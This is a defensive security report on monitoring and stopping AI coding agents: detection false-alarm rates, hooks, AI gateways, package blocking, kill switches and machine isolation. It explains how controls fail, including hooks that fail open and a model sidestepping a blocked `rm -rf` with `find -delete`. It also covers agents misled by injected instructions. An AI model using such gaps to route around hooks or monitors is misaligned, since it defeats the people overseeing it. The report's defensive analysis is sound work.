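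*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a similar upper limit on the false alarm rate for a different kind of product, a scanner that checks skills before an agent uses them. The scanner gave no false alarms on 270 benign skills, and the paper gives a 95% interval of zero to 1.4% for the rate. The upper limit is slightly higher because the paper uses a different type of interval.

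At Uber's volume, even a low false-alarm rate produces many alerts. The table assumes 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and ten minutes of an analyst's time for each false alarm.

| False alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a day | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Upper limit for Uber's ADR on ADR-Bench | About 115 | About 19 |
| 5.5% | Uber's ADR on AgentDojo | About 545 | About 91 |
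| 13% | ALRPHFS on ADR-Bench | About 1,300 | About 217 |

At the highest of these rates, Uber would need about 27 analysts working eight-hour days just to dismiss false alarms. That supports Li and colleagues' decision to put precision first, even if that means missing some attacks. A team that receives 1,300 false alarms a day will soon stop reading alerts carefully and will then miss attacks that the detector flagged.

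The value of an alert also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches two-thirds of attacks. It would catch about seven of the ten attacks in 10,000 sessions. If analysts also got 115 false alerts, only about 6% of their alerts would be true. At Uber, 34% of alerts were true, probably because credential exposure is fairly common and the real false alarm rate is below the upper limit.

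These estimates assume that benchmark tasks resemble real sessions. A real session can last for hours and include far more than 28.5 tool calls, which gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. The benign tasks also aren't fully independent, since GPT-4 wrote some of them as variations on others. For both reasons, the true upper limit could be higher than 1.2%. The rate might be lower for sessions that are shorter and simpler than a benchmark task.

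### CrowdStrike's and SentinelOne's methods

CrowdStrike announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, a feature of its SIEM, on 4 November 2026. The feature learns the normal behaviour of each agent and of the person who runs it, flags deviations even when the agent has broken no rule, and adds the result to a risk score for the person and the computer. CrowdStrike argues that the hardest agent to catch is one that an attacker has manipulated, or that has drifted from its task, without violating any policy.

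CrowdStrike's own AI agents then investigate the deviation across the endpoint, user accounts, cloud and network, reach a verdict and show their reasoning. Like Uber's system, this one has a cheap first pass and a more expensive second one, but CrowdStrike's first pass looks for unusual behaviour instead of having a model read every session. It could therefore miss an attack that looks like the monitored agent's normal work, and the second pass would never examine it.

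Linking an agent's baseline to its owner's may reduce false alarms. If a developer joins the payments team, it would make sense for both the developer's activity and the assistant's to change. But adding an agent's odd behaviour to an employee's risk score could make that employee look suspicious for something a poisoned web page caused. An analyst would have to check who or what started the activity before drawing any conclusion about the employee.

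The investigating agents were generally available in November, but Agent Insider Threat Detection was not. CrowdStrike listed it for "Q4", probably the last quarter of its financial year, which ends in January. In the announcement, CrowdStrike promises a verdict "in seconds" that defenders can trust, but gives no detection or false alarm rate.

According to Help Net Security, SentinelOne's Singularity ADR first blocks actions that its policies define as bad, then applies the behavioural detections that SentinelOne already uses for ordinary threats. A separate function, intent drift detection, flags cases where what an agent did differs from what someone asked it to do.

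Existing detections should work when a manipulated agent behaves like malware, for example by stealing a key. They are less likely to help when an approved agent makes a mistake with ordinary commands, such as deleting the wrong project folder, because the events on the computer look normal. Canale and Soulis found a similar problem in agent discovery, where harmless programs can behave exactly like agents.

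Intent drift detection is meant to catch that kind of mistake, but it has to infer what the user wanted from a short prompt. Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether "Clean up this project" includes deleting old test data. Corde told Alspach that SentinelOne monitors for drift with "a detection layer", but did not explain how it works. Neither the interview nor the launch announcement gives accuracy figures.

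### Independent tests

A limited search in December 2026 found no independent test of CrowdStrike's or SentinelOne's agent products, though one may exist. Until customers can read such a test, they can judge the products only by the companies' descriptions and their own trials.

In June 2026, AMTSO published draft guidelines for review on testing products that protect AI agents, wherever the products run. Contributors include employees of testing laboratories and security software companies. Under the guidelines, testers should measure false alarms and disruption to ordinary work, and distinguish between a product that stops an attack and one that only reports it.

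The guidelines also deal with problems that ordinary malware tests don't have. A security product shouldn't get credit when the agent's own model refuses a malicious instruction, so testers should first check that the attack works with the product switched off. When the model's behaviour varies, they should run the test several times and publish the spread of results.

Behavioural baselines are especially hard to test because testers normally reset everything between attacks, which could erase the history a product needs. AMTSO asks testers to describe any learned behaviour they deliberately keep. For a product like CrowdStrike's, a fair test would need a period of realistic work before the first attack, and the result would depend partly on the length of that period.

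Two laboratories have published test plans for related products. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 scenarios for AI firewalls, which filter text going into and out of language models. Eight check for false alarms, and products lose marks if they block an attack without recording it. SecureIQLab aimed to publish results in August 2026. In April, NSS Labs (2026) announced a broader method that includes agents and their tool calls. NSS Labs plans to test each product only on the features its maker advertises.

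The closest published results are for web application firewalls, which protect websites and online services. Nine of the 12 that SecureIQLab tested scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. These products filter traffic to an application, so their scores are weak evidence of whether an endpoint product can recognise when a coding assistant is doing something harmful.

Ordinary EDR tests don't settle the question either. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) used a 14-step attack and also assessed how much noise the products generated. MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK, ran an evaluation in December 2025 that included CrowdStrike, but SentinelOne was not among the listed participants. Good results in such tests are evidence that a sensor detects conventional intrusions, which is useful when an attacker uses an agent to carry one out.

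The academic paper *AgentCanary* (2026) tested three open-source defences for agents with five language models and found that they could make an agent less useful and occasionally worsened its overall score. The effect depended on the model, so a product that works well with one coding assistant may not work as well with another, or with the same assistant after an update.

A yearly certificate is also less useful because agents change often. Liles (2026) proposes continuous independent testing instead in *The times, they are a-changing*. Liles writes for Talos, Cisco's security research group, and Cisco sells products that such a scheme might test.

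Customers who run their own trial will need to include many harmless sessions as well as a few attacks. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to conclude with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Even that rate would produce up to ten false alarms a day at a company with as many sessions as Uber.

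## Checking prompts and tool calls with hooks and gateways

Reading a finished session can show that an agent did harm, but can't prevent the harm. To block a tool call, a product has to inspect it after the model requests it and before the assistant carries it out. A hook does this inside the assistant, and an AI gateway does it on the route between the assistant and the model. CrowdStrike also inspects AI traffic on the computer itself.

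### A tool call through a hook

Anthropic's hook documentation from November 2026 includes a walkthrough of one tool call in Claude Code. The model generates a call to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and its contents, and someone has set up a hook to block such commands.

1. Claude Code pauses before it runs the command. The name of this event is PreToolUse.
2. Claude Code checks whether a hook applies. The one in the example applies only to shell commands that use `rm`, so `npm test` would go ahead without it.
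3. Claude Code starts the hook's script as a separate program and passes it structured data, including the tool's name and the full command.
4. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

The script could also have allowed the command or changed it. In an example from Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, which installs the exact package versions the project has recorded. If a Claude Code hook returns nothing, the command still goes through the assistant's usual permission checks.

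Once the model has the reason for a block, it can try something else. It might request `find /tmp/build -delete`, which has the same effect but doesn't contain `rm`, so this hook wouldn't run. Claude Code and Cursor also support hooks that use a language model to judge the command instead of matching text.

The three assistants offer similar hooks, though the Codex column is older than the others and may be out of date.

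| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Cursor, September 2026 | Codex, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a prompt is sent | Hook can reject it | Hook can reject it | Hook can check it for pasted keys |
| Before a tool call | Every tool except the one that ends a conversation | Every tool, with extra events for shell commands, MCP tools and file reads | Simple shell commands, file edits and MCP tools |
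| Central administration | Managed settings | Device-management software, or a web dashboard on Enterprise plans | A managed requirements file; the company installs the scripts itself |
| If a hook fails | The call normally continues, unless the hook is set to block | The call continues, unless the hook is set to block | The call continues in several cases |

Managing hooks centrally keeps developers from removing ones that get in their way. In Claude Code, a user's own settings can't disable hooks that an administrator installed through managed settings. Administrators of Claude Code and Codex can also block hooks from other sources, since a hook is a program and a malicious project could include one.

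OpenAI's *Hooks* describes another protection against this. Codex won't run an unmanaged hook until the user has reviewed it, and skips it again if anyone changes it. This is a sensible way to stop a malicious hook, but it also means a security hook installed without central management stops working whenever the hook is updated, until each developer approves the new version.

### When a hook fails

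If a hook's script crashes, times out or is missing, the assistant gets no decision from it, and Claude Code and Cursor normally make the tool call anyway. Engineers call this "failing open". An administrator who mistypes a script's path could therefore believe that a rule is protecting every laptop when the script has never run.

Administrators can make hooks fail closed instead by setting `onFailure: "block"` in Claude Code, from version 2.1.295, or `failClosed: true` in Cursor. Mistral's coding assistant, Vibe, has a similar setting, `strict`, which is also off by default. Failing open is a reasonable default for a hook that tidies up code after an edit, but not for one meant to stop stolen credentials from leaving the company.

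Even a working hook script can fail to block a command if it returns the wrong exit code. Programs conventionally report an error with exit code 1, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code normally treats this code as a fault in the hook and runs the command anyway. To block the command, the script has to exit with code 2 or return a valid "deny".

The default can also differ between computers. On Windows, a failed Claude Code hook can block the call if Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, isn't installed. With Git Bash installed, the same hook can fail open. The easiest way to check the default is to remove the hook's script on a test machine and ask the assistant to run a harmless command such as `ls`.

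In May, Codex let some tool calls through when a hook returned a response that Codex didn't yet support. For example, if a hook returned a request for the user's approval, Codex would report an error and run the command without asking the user.

### What a hook can miss

OpenAI calls Codex's tool-call hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". Codex can often do the same work through a different tool, and in May its hooks missed web searches and some shell commands. Claude Code had a similar gap before version 2.1.314, when hooks for its shell tool didn't cover commands started by its Monitor tool.

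A hook, like a session log, receives a command such as `python build.py` but no record of what the script does when it runs. The hook could read the script first, but it would then have to work out from its code what the script will do.

An agent may also run somewhere the hook isn't installed. Cursor's cloud agents can load hooks from a project or from the company's dashboard, but not from the developer's home folder. They sometimes start in a read-only environment, where they can read the project but no hooks run.

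Cursor has hook events that pass on the assistant's reply and its thinking text, so CrowdStrike's claim that hooks miss the model's response isn't true of all hooks. Both events happen after the text is complete, which makes them useful mainly for monitoring.

CrowdStrike's hooks have been available since November and cover six agents. Other companies can also use the agents' hooks, without an EDR sensor. Cursor lists eight partners that have done so, including Snyk, whose product looks for prompt injection and dangerous tool calls.

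### Uber's credential hook

Uber's hook runs in Cursor and Claude Code and blocks prompts that seem to contain a credential. Uber added it because alerts about leaked credentials came too late. Li and colleagues report that there were also too many alerts for people to review.

Besides looking for known patterns, the hook measures a string's entropy, or how random its characters are. The usual formula is:

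H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The string `aaaaaaaa` has an entropy of 0 bits per character, `summer2026` has about 2.9, and a string of 40 different characters has 5.3. A hook can flag strings whose entropy is above a chosen threshold, although Li and colleagues don't report the threshold they used.

A low threshold catches more passwords but also flags ordinary text. Even a high threshold flags some harmless strings, such as the long identifiers that the version-control system Git gives to each saved change, because they look random.

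The hook's precision of 97.2%, based on 206 correct detections and six false ones, does not account for the credentials it missed. If it missed 20, it caught 91% of the total, and if it missed 2,000, it caught 9%. Uber could estimate the number missed by putting many kinds of fake keys into test prompts.

Fixed patterns work well for detecting credentials because there is rarely a good reason to send a key to an outside model, whatever the task. By contrast, `rm -rf /tmp/build` is fine if the developer asked for a clean build and harmful if the folder holds the only copy of someone's work.

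Checking the user's prompt also misses secrets the user never typed. An assistant may read a key from a file while it works and send it to the model with the next request. Cursor has a separate hook that receives a file's contents before the assistant reads them and can refuse access. But if the assistant prints the file with a shell command, the hook that runs beforehand receives the command but not the file's contents.

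### The same call through a gateway

With an AI gateway, the assistant sends its prompt to the gateway instead of directly to the model provider. The gateway can read the prompt because the encrypted connection ends there. It checks the text and forwards it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The model's reply, containing the request to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, comes back through the gateway.

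The gateway can withhold that reply, in which case the assistant never receives the tool call and the folder is not deleted. If the gateway lets the reply through, the command runs on the laptop and the gateway has no direct record of what the command deleted. It receives only the output that the assistant includes in its next prompt.

A network gateway can stop an agent's action before it begins by holding back the model's reply. CrowdStrike argues that network products can't stop an agent's action because the agent runs on the endpoint. That is true of products that only receive a copy of the traffic, and of any network product once the command has started.

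Calls to MCP tools can also go through a gateway, most simply when the MCP server is remote. A local server normally exchanges data with the assistant inside the computer, so that exchange never reaches the gateway. A gateway that handles model traffic can still read the model's request for the tool, and later the result, because both are part of the conversation with the model.

Li and colleagues accept that a gateway is easier to build than their sensor, but they have three objections:

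- *It requires changes to the assistants.* This is true, but the change may be as small as a new server address. Hooks and sensors also need installing.
- *It doesn't work with streaming, in which the model's reply arrives in small pieces.* This seems too strong. A gateway could pass on ordinary text as it arrives and hold back a tool call until it has all the pieces. The assistant would wait slightly longer, and the gateway would need to understand each provider's format.
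- *It captures only part of the information.* This is the most persuasive of the three, and a new server address or better handling of streaming wouldn't fix it.

Li and colleagues suggest that assistants could attach the user's prompt and the model's reasoning to each MCP call, so that a gateway could compare the call with the request. This would help a gateway that handles only tool traffic. A gateway that handles model traffic already receives the user's request, since the assistant sends the conversation to the model. Li and colleagues also list blocking at an MCP gateway as future work, so their objection is to using a gateway as the main source of information.

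The best argument for a gateway is that it can cover computers the company doesn't manage. A contractor's laptop may have no company sensor or hooks, but the contractor's agent still has to use the gateway if that is the only way to reach the company's models. CrowdStrike says its gateway, which is now generally available, enforces policy on managed and unmanaged devices.

A gateway doesn't cover a contractor who uses a personal account with another model provider. The company can block direct connections to providers on its own network, but on a home network it needs some control over the laptop to do so. An agent whose model runs on the same machine may never contact the gateway.

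### Uncertain detection and certain enforcement

A gateway still needs a way to decide which calls to block. In June 2026, SentinelOne announced a planned integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for building and running agents. AgentCore's gateway handles traffic between agents, models and tools. SentinelOne's Prompt Security would check that traffic for prompt injection, personal data and misuse of tools, and send its findings to AgentCore's policy engine, which would then allow or deny each action.

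Detection is *probabilistic* because the detector estimates how likely an attack is and can be wrong. Enforcement is *deterministic*, so the same finding and the same rule always lead to the same decision. For example, if the detector scores a tool call at 0.82 for prompt injection and the company's rule denies anything above 0.8, the gateway will deny every call with that score. If an attacker rewords the instruction and the score falls to 0.6, the gateway will always allow the call.

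SentinelOne promises "consistent allow-or-deny decisions on every agent action". An administrator can predict and test consistent decisions, and a hidden instruction can't cause the policy engine to make an exception, but the decisions are only as accurate as the detector's findings.

Some rules don't need a detector. For example, a company could forbid an agent to call the tool that deletes customer records, regardless of the prompt. This gives much stronger protection than a detector's score, as long as every route to those records passes through the gateway. Blocking a whole tool works badly for a coding assistant's shell, because the shell runs both harmless and harmful commands.

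SentinelOne planned to release the integration later in 2026. It would apply to agents whose traffic goes through AgentCore, so it wouldn't check a Claude Code session on a laptop that connects straight to Anthropic.

### Network inspection on the computer

Endpoint network inspection examines the same conversation as a gateway, but on the laptop. When the reply containing `rm -rf /tmp/build` arrives, CrowdStrike's sensor can read it and identify the program that received it. A gateway needs data from the laptop to identify that program.

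Encryption is a harder problem here because the sensor isn't at either end of the connection. Security products usually solve it by reading the data inside the program before it is encrypted, or by routing the connection through a local intermediary and making the program trust its certificate. The intermediary fails with programs that accept only the provider's certificate. CrowdStrike didn't explain its method in the November announcement, so a customer should ask which agents' traffic the product can read and what happens with the other agents.

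Network inspection was still in early access on macOS in November, so a company that uses mainly MacBooks could only have been testing it. CrowdStrike's announcement described the feature as inspecting traffic. *Falcon Guardian*, the company's product page from later that month, claimed "visibility and enforcement" but didn't say whether the sensor can block a single tool call or only cut the connection.

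CrowdStrike points out that network-only tools miss agents that use a local model. Its own network inspection may have the same gap, because it covers traffic "entering and leaving the endpoint" and traffic between an agent and a local model stays on the endpoint. The Falcon sensor would still record the agent's processes, and a hook would still run if the assistant supported one.

A simpler control is a rule that allows or blocks traffic based only on its destination. It works without decrypting the traffic, and it covers ordinary uploads as well as AI traffic. In Codex, OpenAI applies these rules to commands and the programs they start, so a rule can stop a script from uploading data even if no hook checked the script's contents. Codex's standard sandbox mode turns off network access for commands by default.

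OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for the company's own staff that allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. One blocked domain is `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. These rules would stop many attempts to send out a stolen key, but not an upload to an approved site that the attacker can also read.

### Comparing the methods

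Delay matters because an assistant may make dozens of tool calls in one task. Matching a pattern takes very little time, but checking with a language model can take seconds. Uber's system took 2.3 seconds to check tasks that needed only its first pass and 29.7 seconds to check those that also needed the second. An average ADR-Bench task has 28.5 tool calls, so a hook that added 2.3 seconds to each call would make the task about a minute longer, and one that added 29.7 seconds would make it 14 minutes longer. Uber's times are for reading a whole session, so checking one call may be quicker, but a developer would notice even the shorter delay.

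| | Hook | AI gateway | Endpoint network inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Prompts and tool calls; in some assistants, results and replies | Prompts, replies and remote tool calls sent through it | AI traffic entering or leaving the computer, if the sensor can decrypt it |
| What it can block | A prompt or tool call before it happens | A prompt, a model's reply or a remote tool call | AI traffic, according to CrowdStrike; the details are unclear |
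| Delay | The assistant waits for the hook on each event it covers | An extra network step plus the check; streamed tool calls may have to wait | The time to decrypt and check, if it blocks |
| Dependence on the agent's maker | High: the maker decides which events exist and what happens when a hook fails | Moderate: the agent must let the company change its server address | Lower, but the agent's encryption may prevent inspection |
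| With a local model | Still works | Works only if the agent sends its requests through the gateway | Probably misses the conversation |
| On a computer the company doesn't manage | Only where the user or a project installs it | Works if the agent has to use the company's gateway | Doesn't work without the sensor |

Using several methods together fills some of these gaps. A hook can check a local tool call that never reaches the gateway, and a gateway can check an assistant that has no hooks. But a home-made script that uses a local model has no hooks or gateway, and its conversation with the model never leaves the computer. A security product would have to detect it from the processes it starts, the files it opens and any other connections it makes.

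## Stopping programs, packages and whole agents on the computer

Even without hooks or a gateway, an agent relies on the operating system to start its processes and open its files, so a security sensor can intervene there. The sensor can refuse a package, stop a process or a whole agent, block an agent on every company machine, or disconnect the computer from the network. Broader actions interrupt more legitimate work.

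| Action | What triggers it | Work it interrupts | Harm it may be too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a package | A match with a known malicious package, or a rule such as a minimum age | The installation, and any build that needs the package | None from that package, if the block comes before its code runs |
| Stop one process | A detection rule or an analyst | The command, and anything waiting for its result | Files the process has already read, changed or sent |
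| Stop one agent | An administrator or an automatic policy | The agent's current task | Everything the agent did earlier; commands it started may still be running |
| Bar an agent from all machines | A change to the list of approved agents | Everyone's work with that agent | Everything the agent did earlier on any machine |
| Isolate the computer | An analyst or an automatic workflow | Everything on the machine that needs the network | Theft of keys, which still work from elsewhere |

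### A package poisoned two hours ago

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to add a chart to a web page. The model chooses a charting package and requests `npm install`. Two hours earlier, an attacker took over the publisher's account and released a malicious version. In *Agentic Endpoint Security*, Wermuth uses a similar example to argue for blocking packages before they reach the computer. Wermuth writes for Safety, which sells a product that does this.

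The installation has four steps:

1. npm works out which version to install and which other packages it depends on.
2. npm downloads the packages and unpacks them on the disk.
3. npm runs any install scripts that came with the packages. Publishers often include these for good reasons, such as compiling part of a package for the user's machine.
4. npm reports success, and the assistant carries on with the chart.

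The attacker's code can run in step 3 with the developer's permissions. It could read their Amazon credentials and send them to the attacker before anyone has opened the web page or looked at the package. The best time to block the package is therefore before step 3, which may start only seconds after the download.

Developers can tell npm to skip install scripts, but some packages won't work without them. Skipping them also doesn't make a poisoned package safe, because the attacker can put malicious code in the package itself, where it runs as soon as the web page's program loads the package.

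Some attacks take longer to do their damage. CrowdStrike describes five popular npm packages that attackers changed to deliver malware called Scavenger, which ran a small loader first and then a program that stole information. In an attack like this, a sensor that misses the package may still prevent the theft by blocking the second program.

Packages from well-known publishers can be compromised too. AccuKnox's *Malicious NPM Packages* (2025) reports that a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 180 npm packages, including some published by CrowdStrike.

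### CrowdStrike's package protection

On 2 September 2026, CrowdStrike announced Real-Time Supply Chain Attack Protection, a feature of its existing Falcon sensor that covers npm and PyPI packages on Windows, macOS and Linux. According to the press release, the sensor intercepts `npm install` and `pip install` at the command line. According to a CrowdStrike blog post, it also compares suspicious files with the company's threat intelligence and quarantines any match as npm or pip writes it to disk.

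In the chart example, the sensor would act between steps 2 and 3. The file check matters because the poisoned package may be a dependency of the one the assistant asked for, in which case its name won't appear in the command.

The sensor can apply the same check whether a developer, an assistant or a script started npm, even when a hook would miss the installation.

The check works only if CrowdStrike already knows that the package is malicious, which it may not after two hours. If CrowdStrike flags the package later, the Falcon platform searches its records for machines that installed it and starts an automatic response. This helps a company find out which machines are affected and which keys it needs to replace, but an attacker may already have used those keys.

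An assistant can also get code without npm or PyPI, by copying a project from GitHub or downloading a script with `curl`, so the claim of "no coverage gaps" in CrowdStrike's press release is too strong. Other parts of the sensor might still detect what that code does.

The vendors also disagree about each other's products. CrowdStrike claims standalone scanners report poisoned packages days after they arrive, while Wermuth says Safety's standalone product blocks them in real time. Wermuth also says EDR doesn't see packages, which is no longer true of Falcon. Neither company's account compares the two products on the same attacks.

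### Waiting before installing a new version

A minimum-age rule blocks any package version published less than a set time ago. With a one-day minimum, it would block the two-hour-old package even if nobody had discovered the attack yet.

CrowdStrike's *Compromised NPM Package Used in Supply Chain Attack* (2021) describes how attackers hijacked the account behind a package with more than seven million weekly downloads and used it to spread password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. They controlled the account for only hours, so a one-day rule would have blocked their versions while other people discovered the problem.

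The same rule could also have delayed the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged users to update to patched versions, which were new too. A company with a one-day rule would have had to make an exception or return to an older version it trusted.

The limit is therefore a compromise. A seven-day rule stops an attack discovered on day three, but not one that stays hidden until day ten. It also delays every legitimate update by a week, including urgent security fixes. An assistant that can't install the newest version might choose an older one with a known flaw, even if the new version was harmless.

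Waiting also works only if someone else discovers the attack in the meantime. This isn't a problem if automatic scanners discover most attacks. But if the first companies to install a package discover most of them, the rule protects companies that wait only because others are exposed first.

CrowdStrike's blog post said it plans to let customers set a minimum age, starting in the fourth quarter. On a product page, CrowdStrike describes an automatic fallback to approved versions, different policies for different environments, and notices to developers. The fallback would matter a lot, because an assistant could finish the chart with last month's version instead of stopping or looking for a way around the rule.

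### Blocking or ending a process

If the poisoned package gets through, the sensor can still try to block its install script, because Windows and macOS both let security software refuse a new process before it starts. But at that point the sensor has only the program's file, its command line and its parent process, and for a script called `install.js` these may look the same as for thousands of harmless packages.

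The sensor may therefore have to let the script start and watch what it does. If the script reads the Amazon credentials and contacts an unfamiliar server, a detection rule can trigger the sensor to end the process, but this protects the credentials only if it happens before the script sends them.

Ending a process doesn't undo its work. The operating system frees the process's memory and closes its files, but any changes the process has saved stay on the disk. Processes it started can also keep running after it ends, so a security product has to follow the process tree and end those too.

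Security staff can also block a program by its hash, a fingerprint of the exact contents of its file. Cisco's *SentinelOne Singularity Integration* lists this among the actions they can take through Cisco's software, along with isolating a machine. The hash changes with every update, so a block on one version of a coding assistant won't stop the next. The install script runs in Node.js, and blocking the hash of Node.js would also stop every other program that uses the same version of it.

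### Lists of approved agents

Falcon Guardian's Agent Access Controls determine which agents may run. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that Guardian finds the agents in a company and shuts down any that the company's security team hasn't approved. According to CrowdStrike's blog post, this applies only to "supported AI agent types" on managed computers.

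The strictest kind of allowlist blocks every program that isn't on it. But CrowdStrike describes a list of approved agent types, so a home-made Python script that Guardian doesn't recognise as an agent would presumably still run. A company could block unknown programs with ordinary application control, but developers create new programs all day, so it would have to make many exceptions.

SentinelOne's Singularity ADR has finer controls, according to Help Net Security. Administrators can decide which agents run, who may use them and what the agents can access, and can require approval for high-risk tools. For example, they might let the finance department use an agent with spreadsheets but not with the production database.

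Both lists are useful against unapproved agents that the product can find. They do much less to stop an approved agent that follows a hidden instruction. In the chart example, Claude Code could be on the approved list and still install the poisoned package.

Removing an agent from the list is also a drastic response to one bad session. If 500 developers use Claude Code and one session goes wrong, a company-wide ban interrupts the other 499 developers. That may be worthwhile if an update made the assistant unsafe, but not if the session went wrong because of one web page with malicious instructions.

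### Agents inside editors and interpreters

An agent is easiest to stop when it runs in its own process, but many agents don't. An assistant installed as an extension in the VS Code editor normally shares a process with other extensions, so ending that process also stops extensions that have nothing to do with AI. Killing the whole editor could lose unsaved work.

Python raises a similar problem. The sensor can end one script and leave another running if they run in separate Python processes, but if one process runs three agents, the operating system can only end all three or none. Blocking Python altogether would also stop ordinary scripts.

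A security team could recognise an agent inside a process and still have no way to stop it without stopping everything else in the process. SentinelOne, for example, has published a search for OpenClaw that looks for its current and former names, its files, a scheduled task and a particular network port. The company says its behavioural detections also catch such assistants when someone has renamed them or runs them through another program.

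Often the best option is to end only the processes the agent started. If an assistant inside VS Code opens a shell to run `npm install`, the sensor can end the shell and leave the editor open. This doesn't help when the agent edits a file from within the editor's own process. A hook could block that edit if the assistant supports hooks, and a gateway could cut off the assistant's access to its model.

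SentinelOne says it can stop one agent while the rest of a workflow continues. This is plausible if the agents run in separate processes. If several agents share a process, the product would need some control inside the agents or the platform that runs them. The company's product chief told Alspach that traditional EDR can't see agents inside such platforms, but SentinelOne doesn't explain in its launch material how it stops them.

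Letting the rest of the workflow continue may also be the wrong choice. Suppose one agent collects information from websites and another uses it to change a program. If a hidden instruction has misled the first agent, that agent may already have passed the instruction to the second. Stopping only the first agent would then leave the second working from that instruction.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

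A CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that, at the start of September 2026, the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. Two months later, CrowdStrike announced one. It would let an administrator stop a running agent, keep it from starting again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and remove its access to the company network. It would also record each use in an audit trail.

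At launch, though, the kill switch worked only at the gateway, and the endpoint version was to follow. In late November, CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response* page still described only a way to cut off chosen AI models and providers at the gateway. The page listed cutting off a chosen type of agent at the gateway as "coming soon" and didn't mention an endpoint version.

Cutting off a model keeps an agent from getting its next tool call but doesn't end a command already running. If the administrator used the switch during `npm install`, the poisoned package's script could still finish. An agent might also continue with another provider or a local model if its settings allow it.

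The late-November version could also block too many people. If an administrator cuts off Anthropic's models because of one misbehaving assistant, everyone whose agents reach those models through the gateway may lose access. The endpoint version should be more precise, but CrowdStrike hasn't explained how it will handle agents that share a process.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a more basic objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, arguing that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time. For example, a script can send the stolen Amazon key within seconds, so an administrator who has to read an alert and press a button will almost certainly be too late. The switch is more useful against an agent that keeps causing damage for minutes or hours.

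Other companies offer similar controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists products from Straiker and JetStream Security that can disable individual agents. A product from Trust3 AI can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Acting automatically is faster, but it also means that mistakes take effect sooner.

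A kill switch on a laptop can't stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Even an ordinary coding assistant may have started a cloud job that keeps running after the laptop's sensor ends the local program.

### Isolating the computer

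Isolation is the broadest action a sensor can take on one machine. In the chart example, it would stop the poisoned script from sending more data or reaching other company computers. It would also stop the developer from uploading finished code, reading email or joining a call.

Programs on the isolated computer keep running unless the sensor also ends them, so a script that is deleting files can continue. An attacker who has stolen a key can still use it from another computer, so the company also has to cancel the key with the service that issued it.

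The main advantage of isolation is that it is easy to reverse. If the alert was false, an analyst can restore the connection, and the files and open programs are usually still there. A process that the sensor has ended can't resume where it stopped.

Some products can decide on this action automatically. CRN India's *CrowdStrike unleashes new agentic, outcome-driven AI innovations* describes a workflow that uses a language model to decide whether company policy calls for containing a device. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026) reported that SentinelOne announced automatic responses in August 2026, with customers deciding where the software may act alone and where it must wait for a person.

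SentinelOne says people can override every action its AI takes, though an override can't always reverse the effects. An analyst can lift a laptop's isolation, but nobody can recover what a process held in memory after the sensor ends it. It would therefore make sense to let the software automatically isolate a developer's laptop before letting it end a database program, even though isolation sounds more severe.

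### Builds and changes left half-finished

Stopping an installation halfway can leave a project without some of its packages. The developer can usually fix this in a few minutes by deleting the package folder and reinstalling everything. An assistant might mistake the missing packages for a fault in the code and waste more time trying to fix that.

Stopping an agent in the middle of an edit can be worse. Suppose it is renaming a function used in 30 files and the sensor stops it after 12. The program will no longer work, and the developer has to finish the change or reverse it. Git makes reversing it fairly easy if the developer committed the code before the agent started.

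Changes outside the project are harder to repair. If an agent is stopped while moving customer records to a new database, some records could end up in both places and others in neither. A well-designed migration can reverse or resume its work, but a script the agent has just written may not be able to do either. Stopping an agent is least harmful between tool calls, but a sensor that reacts to suspicious behaviour will often have to act during one.

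When CrowdStrike's package feature flags a package, it searches the whole company for past installations and can then start an automatic response. If it wrongly flags a popular package, the response could disrupt every developer who uses that package. Customers could reduce this risk by requiring a person's approval before the software acts on more than, say, ten machines.

### The faulty update of July 2024

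Faults in security software can also cause harm. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon sensors on Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks had to interrupt services.

The update changed the sensor's detection data but not its code. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, the new data used 21 input values, while the code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory past the end of the list of inputs and crashed. Part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

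CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing when they restarted. Staff often had to start each machine in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Even customers who had chosen to delay new sensor versions received the faulty data, because that setting didn't apply to this kind of update.

CrowdStrike then added a check to stop the sensor from reading beyond the list, and expanded its tests. It also began releasing detection data in stages and gave customers control over when they receive it. In 2025, Microsoft started a private preview of a Windows platform that lets security companies run more of their software outside the kernel, where a crash is less likely to stop the whole computer.

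These changes make the same accident less likely, but the underlying risk remains because software that can stop any process needs extensive privileges, and CrowdStrike keeps adding functions to the same sensor.

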